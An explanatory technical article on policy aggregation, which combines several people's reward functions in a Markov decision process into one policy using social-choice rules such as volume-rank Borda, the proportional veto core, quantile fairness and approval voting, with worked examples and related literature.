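# Policy aggregation: combining people's different reward functions into one policy by social choice

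## The problem: many reward functions, one policy

Policy aggregation is the problem of choosing one course of action for an AI system when the people it serves want different things from it. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, gave the problem its name and its formal statement. The paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and Alamdari and colleagues also showed it at that year's workshop on pluralistic alignment, the effort to design AI systems that reflect the differing values of many people. (A different paper with the same first author, *Remembering to Be Fair* by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), which went on to the ICML conference in 2024, deals with fairness that depends on the history of past decisions.)

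Early work on aligning AI with human values mostly dealt with a single teacher. In inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, a program observes one person's actions and works backwards to the rewards that would make those actions best. By 2023 the discussion had moved on to large groups and whole societies, with OpenAI running a programme called "democratic inputs to AI" and Meta holding a citizens' assembly on AI governance. A group may have no course of action that all its members think best.

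### One world, several reward functions

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. It has a finite set of states (the situations the system can be in), a finite set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. Alamdari and colleagues use a version with n reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ, each representing how much one person values each action in each state.

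Everyone shares the same states, actions and transitions, so people can differ only in their reward functions. This is restrictive because two people may agree about what would be good but disagree about what an action will lead to, and the model doesn't represent that kind of disagreement separately. The paper lets reward functions reflect "subjective beliefs" as well as values and priorities. It also assumes that someone has already learned each person's reward function accurately, which is itself a hard problem.

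A policy is a rule π giving the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state, and stochastic otherwise. A person's return from a policy is the reward he or she can expect from it on average over the long run:

J_i(π) = lim (T→∞) (1/T) · E[ R_i(s₁, a₁) + … + R_i(s_T, a_T) ]

The return can also be discounted by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, for some γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Either way, a person prefers the policy with the higher return and is indifferent between policies with equal returns.

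Suppose there is one state and three actions. Action a is Ann's favourite, b is Ben's, and c is a compromise.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ben's reward | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

Ann would have the system do a forever, and Ben would have it do b forever. If the system always does c, each gets a return of 0.6. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b, each gets 0.5 on average, so both prefer that it always do c.

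### The occupancy polytope

With a single state, a policy is just three probabilities, which give how often each action happens. With several states, how often an action happens also depends on how often the system visits each state, and what it does in one state affects how often it visits the others. The occupancy measure of a policy, written d(s, a), is the long-run share of time that the system spends in state s taking action a.

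For example, suppose a warehouse is either normal or at risk. An inspection makes it normal at the next step. If it is normal and nobody inspects it, it has an even chance of becoming at risk. Under the policy "inspect only when at risk", the warehouse is normal two thirds of the time and at risk one third of the time, so d(normal, leave) = 2/3, d(at risk, inspect) = 1/3, and the other two entries are zero. For someone who cares only about the cost of inspections and values each at −1, the policy's return is −1/3.

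Not every table of shares is achievable. In the average-reward case, a valid occupancy measure has to satisfy three sets of conditions:

- d(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action;
- the entries d(s, a) add up to 1;
- for every state s, Σₐ d(s, a) = Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) · d(s′, a′).

The last condition is that the share of time spent in a state equals the share of steps that lead into it. In the warehouse, the normal state accounts for 2/3 of the time. Half of the steps from the normal state lead back to it, which contributes 1/3. All steps from the at-risk state lead to the normal state after inspection, which contributes the other 1/3. For discounted rewards, the right-hand side becomes (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) · d(s′, a′), where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) derive this form in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*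 by separating the first step of a run from the later ones.

These conditions are all linear, so the occupancies that satisfy them form a polytope, which is like a convex polygon but in any number of dimensions. It is called the occupancy polytope. Because it is convex, any weighted average of two achievable occupancies is also achievable.

Its great convenience is what it does to returns. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs (s, a), of the probability of that pair at step t times R_i(s, a). Averaging over all steps turns those probabilities into d(s, a), and what remains is

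J_i(π) = Σ_{s, a} d(s, a) · R_i(s, a),

the dot product of the occupancy measure and the reward function. As a function of the policy's own probabilities the return can be a tangled thing, but as a function of occupancy it is a straight line.

Choosing a point in the polytope amounts to choosing a policy, because dividing each occupancy by the total for its state recovers the policy: π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ_{a′} d(s, a′). If the system never visits a state, that total is zero and the formula is undefined, so Alamdari and colleagues give every action equal probability there.

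For Ann and Ben the flow condition holds automatically, because every action leads back to the only state. Three non-negative shares that add up to 1 form a triangle, and its corners are "always a", "always b" and "always c". *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves a lemma that, in general, the corners of the occupancy polytope are the deterministic policies. Ann's return at any point of the triangle is d(a) + 0.6·d(c), so the policies she likes equally well lie along parallel lines. One of these lines runs from the "always c" corner to the point on the opposite side where the system does a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time.

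Ann and Ben can agree to improve any policy that sometimes does a and sometimes does b. If a small share ε moves from each of these actions to c, Ann loses ε on a and gains 0.6 × 2ε on c, a net gain of 0.2ε, and Ben gains the same amount. Economists call a policy Pareto optimal when no other policy is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Here the Pareto optimal policies lie on two sides of the triangle, the one from a to c and the one from c to b. Along those sides, any change that is better for one of them is worse for the other, so unanimity can't narrow the choice further.

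### Voting, and why nobody can list the policies

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, has many rules for such conflicts. Under plurality, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Under approval voting, each voter marks every option they find acceptable, and the most approved option wins. A variant called k-approval works from rankings and counts each voter's top k options as approved. The Borda count also works from rankings. An option earns one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it, so with m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and the last gets 0.

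These rules can give different results for the same ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Three voters rank them A, B, C, D; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A.

| Candidate | Plurality | 2-approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| B | 7 | 16 | 44 |
| C | 6 | 11 | 38 |
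| D | 0 | 7 | 20 |

A wins under plurality, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last. B wins under 2-approval and Borda. C wins under none of the three rules but would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. Theorists have argued since the eighteenth century about whether B or C should win, but few of them favor plurality. Procaccia (2025) calls it "highly problematic" in the lecture slides *Voting Rules*.

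Suppose Ann and Ben vote on the three actions. Ann ranks them a, c, b and Ben ranks them b, c, a. Plurality gives a tie between a and b. 2-approval picks c. Borda gives a three-way tie, with two points for each action.

The Borda tie is a little suspicious, because it would be the same whether both people valued the compromise at 0.1 or at 0.9. At 0.1, both would prefer a coin toss between a and b, which still gives them 0.5 each, but the coin toss is not on the ballot. A vote over the corners of the triangle leaves out the infinitely many policies in between.

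Even the corners soon become too numerous to rank. A deterministic policy picks one action for each state, so the number of such policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Alamdari and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated inspection problem with five warehouses. Each warehouse is in one of three stages, so there are 3⁵ = 243 states. At each step the system can inspect one warehouse or do nothing, so there are six actions. This problem is small by the standards of reinforcement learning, but it has 6²⁴³, or about 10¹⁸⁹, deterministic policies, which is too many for any computer to write out even one person's ranking of them.

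*Policy Aggregation* gets around this problem by measuring volume instead of counting options. Where an ordinary voting rule would use the number of options that a person ranks below a policy, it uses the share of the occupancy polytope's volume that the person finds no better than that policy. The Borda count is easy to adapt because it is already based on proportions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that shares Procaccia as an author, define an option's Borda score as the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. This definition works for both a finite set of rivals and a continuum.

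### Two earlier problems

In an earlier paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) also look for a single policy when several people have different reward functions in one decision process. But they assume that each person's reward function is a noisy copy of one true reward function, and they judge a policy by how well it does on the true one. They argue that if the teachers' rewards diverged wildly, the combined policy might not amount to coherent behaviour, and that without a ground truth there would be nothing to measure its quality against. They also borrow an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared moral rules to a grammar that people share but apply imperfectly.

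Their benchmark is the uniform mixture, the policy that picks one teacher at random and imitates that teacher throughout. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions on the noise, it comes within a bounded distance of the best policy, and that in the worst case no algorithm can beat it, even with unlimited data. The example of Ann and Ben shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the true rewards are 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.6 for c. The best action is c, but Ann demonstrates only a and Ben only b, so the uniform mixture never tries c and earns only 0.5. For problems with one state, Noothigattu and colleagues can sometimes do better. They describe each action by known features and look for the feature weights that best explain how often the teachers choose each action. In simulations with 500 teachers, this method found the best action in cases where most teachers chose a different one.

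All of this assumes a truth that the teachers can be wrong about, and policy aggregation has no such truth. Ann is not mistaken about a, and observing her more closely will not bring her reward function closer to Ben's. Halpern and colleagues find the same assumption in the training of language models, where standard methods treat conflicting human judgements as noisy observations of a common truth. They argue that when people disagree about values, fitting a single reward function is no longer only estimation but also aggregates their preferences, whether or not anyone intended it to.

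Multi-objective reinforcement learning is closer in form, since it too has several reward functions and no truth behind them. Its usual method is to fold the returns into one number and then maximise that number. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, are a recent example. They give each stakeholder a reward function and combine the N resulting values x₁ to x_N with a generalised p-mean:

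( (x₁ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ) / N )^(1/p)

At p = 1 the p-mean is the average, so it picks the same policy as the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of returns. At p = 0 it is defined as the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare. At p = −∞ it is the smallest return, which gives the egalitarian rule of maximising the return of the worst-off person. Ann and Ben are an easy case because "always c" wins at every p in this range. The average of their returns is 0.5 + 0.1·d(c), which is at most 0.6, and for p ≤ 1 a p-mean never exceeds the average. "Always c" gives both of them exactly 0.6, so its p-mean is 0.6 for every p.

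Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can produce a very different policy. They propose a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains, for every p from −∞ to 1, at least one policy that reaches a fixed fraction of the best possible score. In a public-health example with that fraction set at 0.60, the portfolio has three policies, each favouring different age and education groups, and the health organisation's staff choose among them.

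The result can also depend on whether people's returns are combined before or after taking the expectation. Suppose a coin toss settles a single decision between a and b. Ann and Ben each have an expected return of 0.5, so the smaller of their expected returns is 0.5. But one of them gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, so the expected value of the smaller return is 0. The portfolio method works with either order, while Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia compare expected returns throughout.

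Both approaches use the occupancy polytope. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), for example, computes welfare-maximising policies for several agents by convex optimisation over occupancy measures. But folding requires the size of each person's return, and rescaling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest sum of returns. A voting rule requires only each person's ranking of the policies.

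## Why the scale of a reward should not decide the outcome

Ann's and Ben's rewards for the actions a, b and c add up to 1, 1 and 1.2, so the utilitarian rule picks c. Doubling Ann's rewards to 2, 0 and 1.2 changes the totals to 2, 1 and 1.8, so the rule picks a, her favourite. Ann's preferences need not change for this to happen, since the doubled rewards rank all the policies in the same order. In general, if Ann's original rewards are multiplied by k, the rule picks b when k is below 2/3, c when k is between 2/3 and 1.5, and a when k is above 1.5.

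Adding a constant to one person's rewards never changes the utilitarian choice, because it changes the total by the same amount for every policy, but it can change the egalitarian choice. If we add 1 to each of Ben's rewards, his return is at least 1 whatever the system does, while Ann's is at most 1. Ann is then never better off than Ben, so the egalitarian rule maximizes her return and picks a. Doubling Ann's rewards also changes the egalitarian choice, but to her disadvantage. The system now does c 62.5% of the time and b the rest, which gives each of them a return of 0.75. On Ann's original scale, her return falls from 0.6 to 0.375.

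Alamdari and colleagues conclude that a good method of aggregation should ignore such changes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- A person's behaviour reveals his or her reward function at best up to affine rescaling, which means multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.
- There is no common unit for comparing one person's rewards with another's.
- So the collective choice should stay the same when anyone's reward function is replaced by an affine rescaling of it.

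### Volume rank

Their own method has this property because it uses a person's reward function only to put policies in order. For person i and a return v, let

F_i(v) = (volume of the part of the occupancy polytope where i's return is at most v) / (volume of the whole polytope).

The volume rank of a policy π for person i, F_i(J_i(π)), is the probability that a policy drawn uniformly at random from the polytope is no better for that person than π.

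To prove invariance, we replace R_i with αR_i + β, where α is positive. The entries of an occupancy measure add up to 1, so every return J becomes αJ + β, and the ranking of policies by return stays the same. The policies no better than π are therefore the same as before and fill the same volume. The polytope's total volume doesn't change either, because the polytope depends only on the transitions and, with discounting, on the starting state.

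In Ann and Ben's triangle, the policies that Ann values as much as "always c" form a line from c to the point 60% of the way from b to a. The part of the triangle on b's side of that line contains every policy she likes no better than c. It has the same height as the whole triangle and 60% of its base, so it has 60% of the area, and Ann's volume rank for c is F(c) = 0.6. By symmetry, Ben's is also 0.6.

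An option's volume rank need not equal its reward, though the two happen to be equal for c here. For Ann, F(v) = v²/0.6 for returns up to 0.6 and 1 − (1 − v)²/0.4 above that. A coin toss between a and b, which gives her a return of 0.5, has a volume rank of only about 0.42. The curve is S-shaped, so raising her return from 0.55 to 0.65 adds 0.19 to her volume rank, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds less than 0.02. A rule that adds up volume ranks would therefore give little weight to small improvements for someone near the bottom.

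### Reward shaping

Engineers often add extra rewards to help a program learn faster, which they call reward shaping. In the potential-based kind, the engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. This is usually not an affine rescaling, because different steps get different bonuses. But it does no harm to volume ranks, and the flow constraints show why. The extra return from a policy with occupancy d is

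Σ_{s, a} d(s, a) · [ γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ].

When the terms are grouped by state, the potential Φ(s) is multiplied by the discounted flow into s minus the total occupancy of s. The flow constraint for discounted rewards makes this difference equal to −(1 − γ)μ(s), so the whole sum is −(1 − γ) Σ_s μ(s)Φ(s). This doesn't depend on d, so every policy's return changes by the same constant. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) gives the intuition that only the potential of the initial state affects the return, and the policy has no influence on the initial state.

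With average rewards, γ is 1 and the constant is zero. In the single-warehouse example, an engineer might add 10 points whenever the warehouse goes from at risk to normal and subtract 10 whenever it goes back. In the long run the two changes happen equally often, so the points cancel.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives a converse for discounted rewards. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way only if they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling, or changes that affect how the reward depends on the next state but not its expected value. The last kind doesn't arise here, since Alamdari and colleagues' rewards depend only on the state and the action.

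### How much behaviour reveals

If Ann always chooses her best action, watching her reveals far less than her reward function up to affine rescaling. If her rewards for b and c were swapped, she would still do a every time, but "always c" would become her worst policy, with a volume rank of 0 instead of 0.6. Someone who only sees Ann do a can't tell whether c is a decent compromise for her or the worst thing the system could do.

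Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what unlimited data of different kinds can reveal about a reward function. Optimal behaviour determines a reward function only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. Ann's rewards for b and c could therefore be anything below her reward for a. This is fine for a program that serves only Ann, since it needs only her best policy. Policy aggregation also requires her ranking of the policies she would never choose herself, because the compromise is usually one of them.

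Ann's mistakes help because they show how much she prefers one action to another. In a common model called Boltzmann rationality, people choose better actions more often, and the odds depend on how much better those actions are. The odds that Ann does a rather than c are exp(β(1 − 0.6)), where β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is 5, she does a about 7 times as often as c, and c about 20 times as often as b. The logarithms of these odds are 2 and 3, so c is three fifths of the way from b to a, which is enough to calculate her volume ranks.

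Skalse and colleagues prove that when β is known, this kind of behaviour determines even the scale of the rewards, so "at best up to affine rescaling" is not strictly true. But the scale depends on the value of β, and the two can't be inferred separately from behaviour alone. If Ann's rewards were twice as large and β half as large, she would make the same choices with the same frequencies. Using one β for both Ann and Ben therefore amounts to assuming a common unit for their rewards.

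One could also offer Ann a choice between c for certain and a lottery that gives a with probability p and b otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.6, then c's value to her is 60% of the way from b's to a's. Skalse and colleagues show that a full set of preferences between lotteries over the system's possible histories fixes a reward function up to shaping, positive scaling and the rewards for steps that can never happen. None of these affects volume ranks, so such preferences provide just the information needed to compute the ranks.

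Alamdari and colleagues assume that the learned reward functions are accurate. This is a strong assumption, because for their purposes an accurate reward function has to put all the policies in the right order. People are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, as Skalse and colleagues point out, so a program that assumes either may learn the wrong order.

### Other rules that ignore scale

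Even if the collective choice shouldn't depend on scale, it doesn't follow that it should depend on volumes. A simpler option is to stretch or shrink each person's returns so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then add them up. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave this rule its name and showed that it is the only one satisfying a weakened version of Arrow's axioms, which come up below. Each return J_i(π) becomes

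(J_i(π) − min J_i) / (max J_i − min J_i).

If Ann's rewards double, the numerator and denominator both double, so the total for c stays at 1.2 and c wins whatever her scale. Alamdari and colleagues apply this same normalisation to the reward functions before they define their rules. Maximising the sum of the normalised rewards would already have made their method invariant to scale, without computing any volumes.

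Some normalisations work less well. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) describes a standard assumption in computational social choice that each person's utilities for all the items add up to 1. Rescaling rewards to fit this assumption removes the multiplier but not the constant. If 1 is added to each of Ann's rewards and each person's rewards are then divided by their sum, the totals for a, b and c are about 0.43, 0.84 and 0.72, and b wins.

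A different weakness of relative utilitarianism is that it depends heavily on each person's best and worst policies. If we add a fourth action d, with a reward of −1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, Ann's returns run from −1 to 1, and her normalised rewards for a, b and c become 1, 0.5 and 0.8. The totals are 1, 1.5 and 1.4, so b wins. Ann gets her second-worst action because a worse one became available, though it is hard to see why d should matter when both people prefer c to it. Kenneth Arrow noticed this kind of sensitivity in 1951, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024).

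Adding d also changes the volume ranks. The triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and the rank of "always c" rises from 0.6 to 0.92 for Ann and to 0.84 for Ben. The sum of the ranks still puts c ahead of b, by 1.76 to about 1.31. At least in this case, one extreme action affects the volume ranks less than it affects the normalised sum.

Nash bargaining is another invariant rule. It starts from a disagreement policy, which is what happens if people fail to agree, and picks the policy that maximises the product of their gains over it. Multiplying Ann's rewards multiplies every product by the same number, and added constants cancel when the disagreement return is subtracted. Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the returns themselves, doesn't subtract a disagreement return, so added constants can change its choice. The disagreement policy is difficult to choose, and it affects the outcome. If it is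 a random choice among a, b and c, the rule picks c. If it is "always b", Ben already has everything he wants, so the outcome stays at b.

### Should intensity count?

A utilitarian might object that all these rules discard important information about how much each person has at stake. If Ann's rewards are twice as large because she has twice as much at stake, the system arguably should do a.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known formal argument for adding up utilities in 1955. He showed that if each person and the group as a whole choose between lotteries by expected utility, and the group follows any unanimous preference, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones. But the theorem does not determine the weights, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out, and a weight on Ann's utility has the same effect as the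 multiplier k. With positive weights, each Pareto optimal policy is a winner for some choice of k. So for Ann and Ben, the theorem rules out only the policies that unanimity already ruled out.

Harsanyi proposed to fill this gap by imagining people judging from behind a veil of ignorance, comparing, say, being Ann under one policy with being Ben under another. He assumed that everyone would make these comparisons in the same way, an assumption that *Fair Utilitarianism* calls "much disputed".

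One reply to the utilitarian is that a reward function learned from choices doesn't contain information about stakes. If the rewards 1, 0, 0.6 and 2, 0, 1.2 fit Ann's choices equally well, the choice between them is arbitrary and shouldn't determine whether she gets her way. This reply is good when choices are the only evidence, but weaker when there is other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* observes that comparisons between people are harder to justify if welfare means private experience than if it means, for example, resources. If Ann's and Ben's rewards both measured money lost, they would have a common unit, and an invariant rule would ignore it. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that using richer, comparable information about welfare is the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem.

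### Arrow, Sen and the irrelevant alternatives

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It proves that no such rule can do all of the following:

- accept every possible combination of individual rankings;
- always produce a complete and consistent group ranking;
- follow unanimous preferences;
- avoid having a dictator, whose preferences always prevail;
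- rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that using numbers instead of rankings doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility if the numbers can't be compared between people. Without such comparisons, a person's rewards for just two options convey only which one they prefer. Ann's rewards for a and c are 1 and 0.6, but an affine rescaling can turn them into 1 and 0.99, or 1000 and 0. If the rule may use only the rewards for a and c, it can therefore use only the fact that she prefers a, and Arrow's theorem applies again. The impossibility persists even when everyone has expected-utility preferences, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, so it doesn't help that people rank policies by expected return.

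Adding up volume ranks gives a complete and consistent ranking, follows unanimous preferences and has no dictator, so it must violate independence. At first, "always c" has a total of 1.2 and "always a" has a total of 1. If Ben's reward for b rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, his volume rank for c falls to 0.3 and the total for c falls to 0.9. This puts a ahead of c, even though neither person has changed their mind about a or c. Relative utilitarianism gives the same totals in this example.

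Whether this is a defect is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that violating independence can leave a rule open to strategic voting and agenda manipulation, but *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls it "an unfortunate idea" to impose independence on ethical aggregation methods. Dhillon and Mertens mainly drop the part of independence that stops a rule from responding to the intensity of preferences. Ben's case shows the appeal of dropping it. If b becomes twice as good for him, c becomes a poorer compromise, and one can only find that out by looking at b.

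Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that rules of this kind still compare people. Relative utilitarianism compares where each person falls between their worst and best options, and the Borda count compares how many options each person ranks below a given one. By the same reasoning, a volume rule compares people when it treats a rank of 0.6 for Ann as equal to a rank of 0.6 for Ben, and the lack of a common unit for rewards doesn't by itself justify that comparison.

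The quality of the comparison depends on which policies are available. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example with five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. Under option y, the four get 1000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x, but y is obviously better. To make the comparison reflect this, Peitler and Schlag add four hypothetical options. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and everyone else gets 1001 toys. Each child's scale then runs from their own death to 1001 toys, so one toy hardly matters and the normalised sum favours y. Volume ranks over lotteries between all six options would also favour y.

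But the occupancy polytope contains only what the system can do. If it can do only x or y, the polytope is a line segment, and x has a volume rank of 1 for four children and 0 for the fifth. The sum is 4 for x and 1 for y, so x wins. Relative utilitarianism has the same problem if it normalises over only the available options. Adding hypothetical outcomes to everyone's scale would solve this, but someone would have to choose them. Peitler and Schlag warn, about a related method, that a planner free to pick the relevant outcomes could justify nearly any decision.

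## Fairness and voting rules over policies, and how they performed

Volume ranks put everyone's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. To combine these preferences, Alamdari and colleagues adapt four rules from social choice theory. The proportional veto core and quantile fairness protect people from policies they rank very low, while approval voting and the Borda count add up votes or scores.

### The proportional veto core

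The economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto core in 1981 for elections with a finite list of options. He wanted x% of the voters to be able to veto x% of the options. If 60% of the voters all prefer the same 40% of the options to some option z, they can block z. The core consists of the options that no group can block. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, lists wind-farm siting and the management of spent nuclear fuel among its later uses.

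*Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* (Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues, 2024) measures options by volume instead of counting them. The paper is about federated learning, where several parties train one model without sharing their data, but the definition also works for policies. A group S of the n people blocks a policy if some region of the occupancy polytope contains at least a fraction 1 − |S|/n + ε of the volume and everyone in S prefers every policy in that region to it, where ε is a small safety margin.

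A single person can therefore block any policy with a volume rank much below 1/n. The whole group can block a policy if everyone prefers even a small region of policies to it, so the policies in the core are very nearly Pareto optimal. Larger groups with similar preferences get stronger guarantees. If seven of ten people have the same reward function, every policy in the core has a volume rank of at least about 0.7 for them.

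The core also limits how much one unusual person can lower everyone else's utility. Chaudhury and colleagues give an example in which all but one of n parties want the same model and the last wants nearly the opposite. The egalitarian rule then leaves everyone with about 1/n of their best possible utility, or 10% with ten parties, while the core guarantees about 90% to each of the nine who agree.

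To find a policy in the core, the algorithm goes through the people one at a time. Each person removes their least favorite remaining policies until they have removed 1/n − ε/(n + 1) of the original volume. This is slightly less than 1/n, so some policies always remain after all n people have had a turn.

Any policy that survives is in the core. Each person likes it at least as much as anything they removed, so if everyone in a group S prefers a region of policies to it, that region can't include anything a member of S removed. The region therefore has at most 1 − |S|/n + |S|ε/(n + 1) of the volume, which is slightly less than the group needs to block the policy.

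Ann and Ben can each veto half of the triangle. As ε shrinks to zero, the core becomes "always c" together with mixtures of c and up to about 9% of either a or b. The algorithm picks one end of this range, depending on who goes first. If Ann does, she removes every policy that gives her less than 0.548. Ben then removes almost everything else, starting with what he likes least, which leaves his favourite of the policies Ann kept. That policy does c 91% of the time and b 9%, which gives Ann a volume rank of 0.5 and Ben one of 0.67. The policies at both ends of the range are in the core, but it seems a little unfair that the order matters.

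### Quantile fairness

A guarantee of 1/n is weak in a large group, since with a hundred people it rules out only each person's worst 1% of policies. Quantile fairness gives a guarantee that doesn't shrink as the group grows. A policy is q-quantile fair if its volume rank is at least q for every person.

The idea comes from *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues, 2023), which studies how to divide items that can't be split. A bundle is q-quantile fair to someone if, with probability at least q, it is at least as good for that person as a random bundle. The paper also describes this in terms of vetoes, where each of n people may strike out a share q of the possible allocations. If they can strike out any allocations they like, then with q = 1/n they can together rule out every allocation. There is much less room for such conflicts if people can only object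 to their own bundles and having more items never hurts.

Policies have a similar structure because returns are linear in occupancy, so a single flat cut through the polytope separates a person's least favourite policies from the rest. An inequality that Branko Grünbaum published in 1960 limits how the slices cut off in this way can be arranged. Any flat cut through the centroid (centre of mass) of a convex body in d dimensions leaves at least (d/(d + 1))ᵈ of the volume on each side. This fraction is 4/9 for a triangle and falls towards 1/e, or about 0.37, as d increases.

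The policy at the centroid of the occupancy polytope therefore has a volume rank of at least 1/e for everyone, however many people there are and whatever they want. More precisely, Alamdari and colleagues prove that with ℓ state-action pairs, a q-quantile fair policy always exists for q = ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1).

They also prove that no higher guarantee is possible in general. Their example has one state, ℓ actions and ℓ people, each of whom dislikes a different action and is indifferent among the rest. Any policy takes some action at least 1/ℓ of the time. For the person who dislikes that action, the policies no better than this one are those that take the action at least as often. These policies form a smaller copy of the polytope, with each side at most (ℓ − 1)/ℓ as long, so they make up at most ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1) of its volume.

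The proof as printed gives each person one action they like, which doesn't work under the paper's definition. With those rewards, choosing uniformly among the actions gives everyone a volume rank of 1 − ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1), which is at least 0.5 and approaches 0.63 as ℓ grows. Reversing the rewards fixes the example, so the theorem is still correct.

Alamdari and colleagues describe their bound as twice as good as the one for indivisible items, but this comparison is now out of date. Babichenko and colleagues had shown that 1/(2e) is achievable if the rainbow version of the Erdős matching conjecture in combinatorics is true. *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran, 2026) raised this to 1/e, the best possible value, under the same conjecture. Its unconditional result uses a less demanding benchmark, a random bundle with fewer items. The remaining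 advantage of the policy result is that it doesn't depend on a conjecture.

The centroid takes no account of what anyone wants. In Ann and Ben's triangle it is a random choice among the three actions, with a volume rank of 0.47 for each of them, while "always c" gives both 0.6. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia therefore look for the policy with the highest possible q, which they call the max-quantile rule. They do this by binary search:

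- Pick a value of q and find the return each person needs for a volume rank of q.
- Use a linear program to check whether any point in the polytope gives everyone at least that return.
- If there is one, try a higher q; otherwise, try a lower one.

At q = 0.5, Ann and Ben each need a return of 0.548, and c gives each of them 0.6. At q = 0.75, they each need 0.684, which is impossible because their returns never add up to more than 1.2. At q = 0.625, they each need 0.613, which is still slightly too much. The search converges on 0.6 and on the policy "always c".

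The linear programs are easy to solve. Most of the computation goes into finding the returns that correspond to each q, which requires estimating volumes in many dimensions. Randomised algorithms can approximate these volumes in polynomial time.

### Approval voting

Under alpha-approval, each person approves every policy whose volume rank is at least alpha, and the policy with the most approvals wins. At an alpha of 0.9, people approve only their top 10% of policies. At an alpha of 1, they approve only their best policies, so the rule becomes plurality voting.

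If alpha is at most 1/e, everyone approves of the centroid, so finding a winner is easy. At the other extreme, Alamdari and colleagues prove that plurality is hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the largest possible number of approvals.

The proof turns the problem of finding the largest independent set in a network, which is known to be hard even to approximate, into a vote over policies. An independent set is a set of points with no two joined by a link. For any network, the proof builds a decision process with a person for each point and a state for each link. In each state, the system must side with one of the two people at the ends of the link, and it then moves to a random state. A person gets a reward of 1 whenever the system sides with them, so they approve a policy only if it sides with them on all their links.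 Two people who share a link can never both approve a policy, so the sets of people who can all approve the same policy are exactly the independent sets.

A similar argument shows that finding a winner is NP-hard for every alpha above 7/8. It starts from the problem of making as many "x or y" statements true as possible. Each person wants the system to take a particular action in each of two states, and their return is the sum of the probabilities of those two actions. A volume rank above 7/8 requires a sum above 1.5, so both probabilities must be above one half. Rounding them to 0 or 1 then gives a solution to the original problem. The theorems don't cover values of alpha between 1/e and 7/8.

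In practice, the computation is manageable for small groups. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia use an integer program with one variable per person, which is 1 if the policy has to satisfy that person and 0 otherwise. With ten people there are only 1,024 combinations, and a linear program can check each one.

For Ann and Ben, the result depends heavily on alpha. When alpha is at most 0.6, both approve of c. At 0.9, each approves only of policies that give them a return of at least 0.8. No policy does that for both, so every policy that one of them approves of ties for first place.

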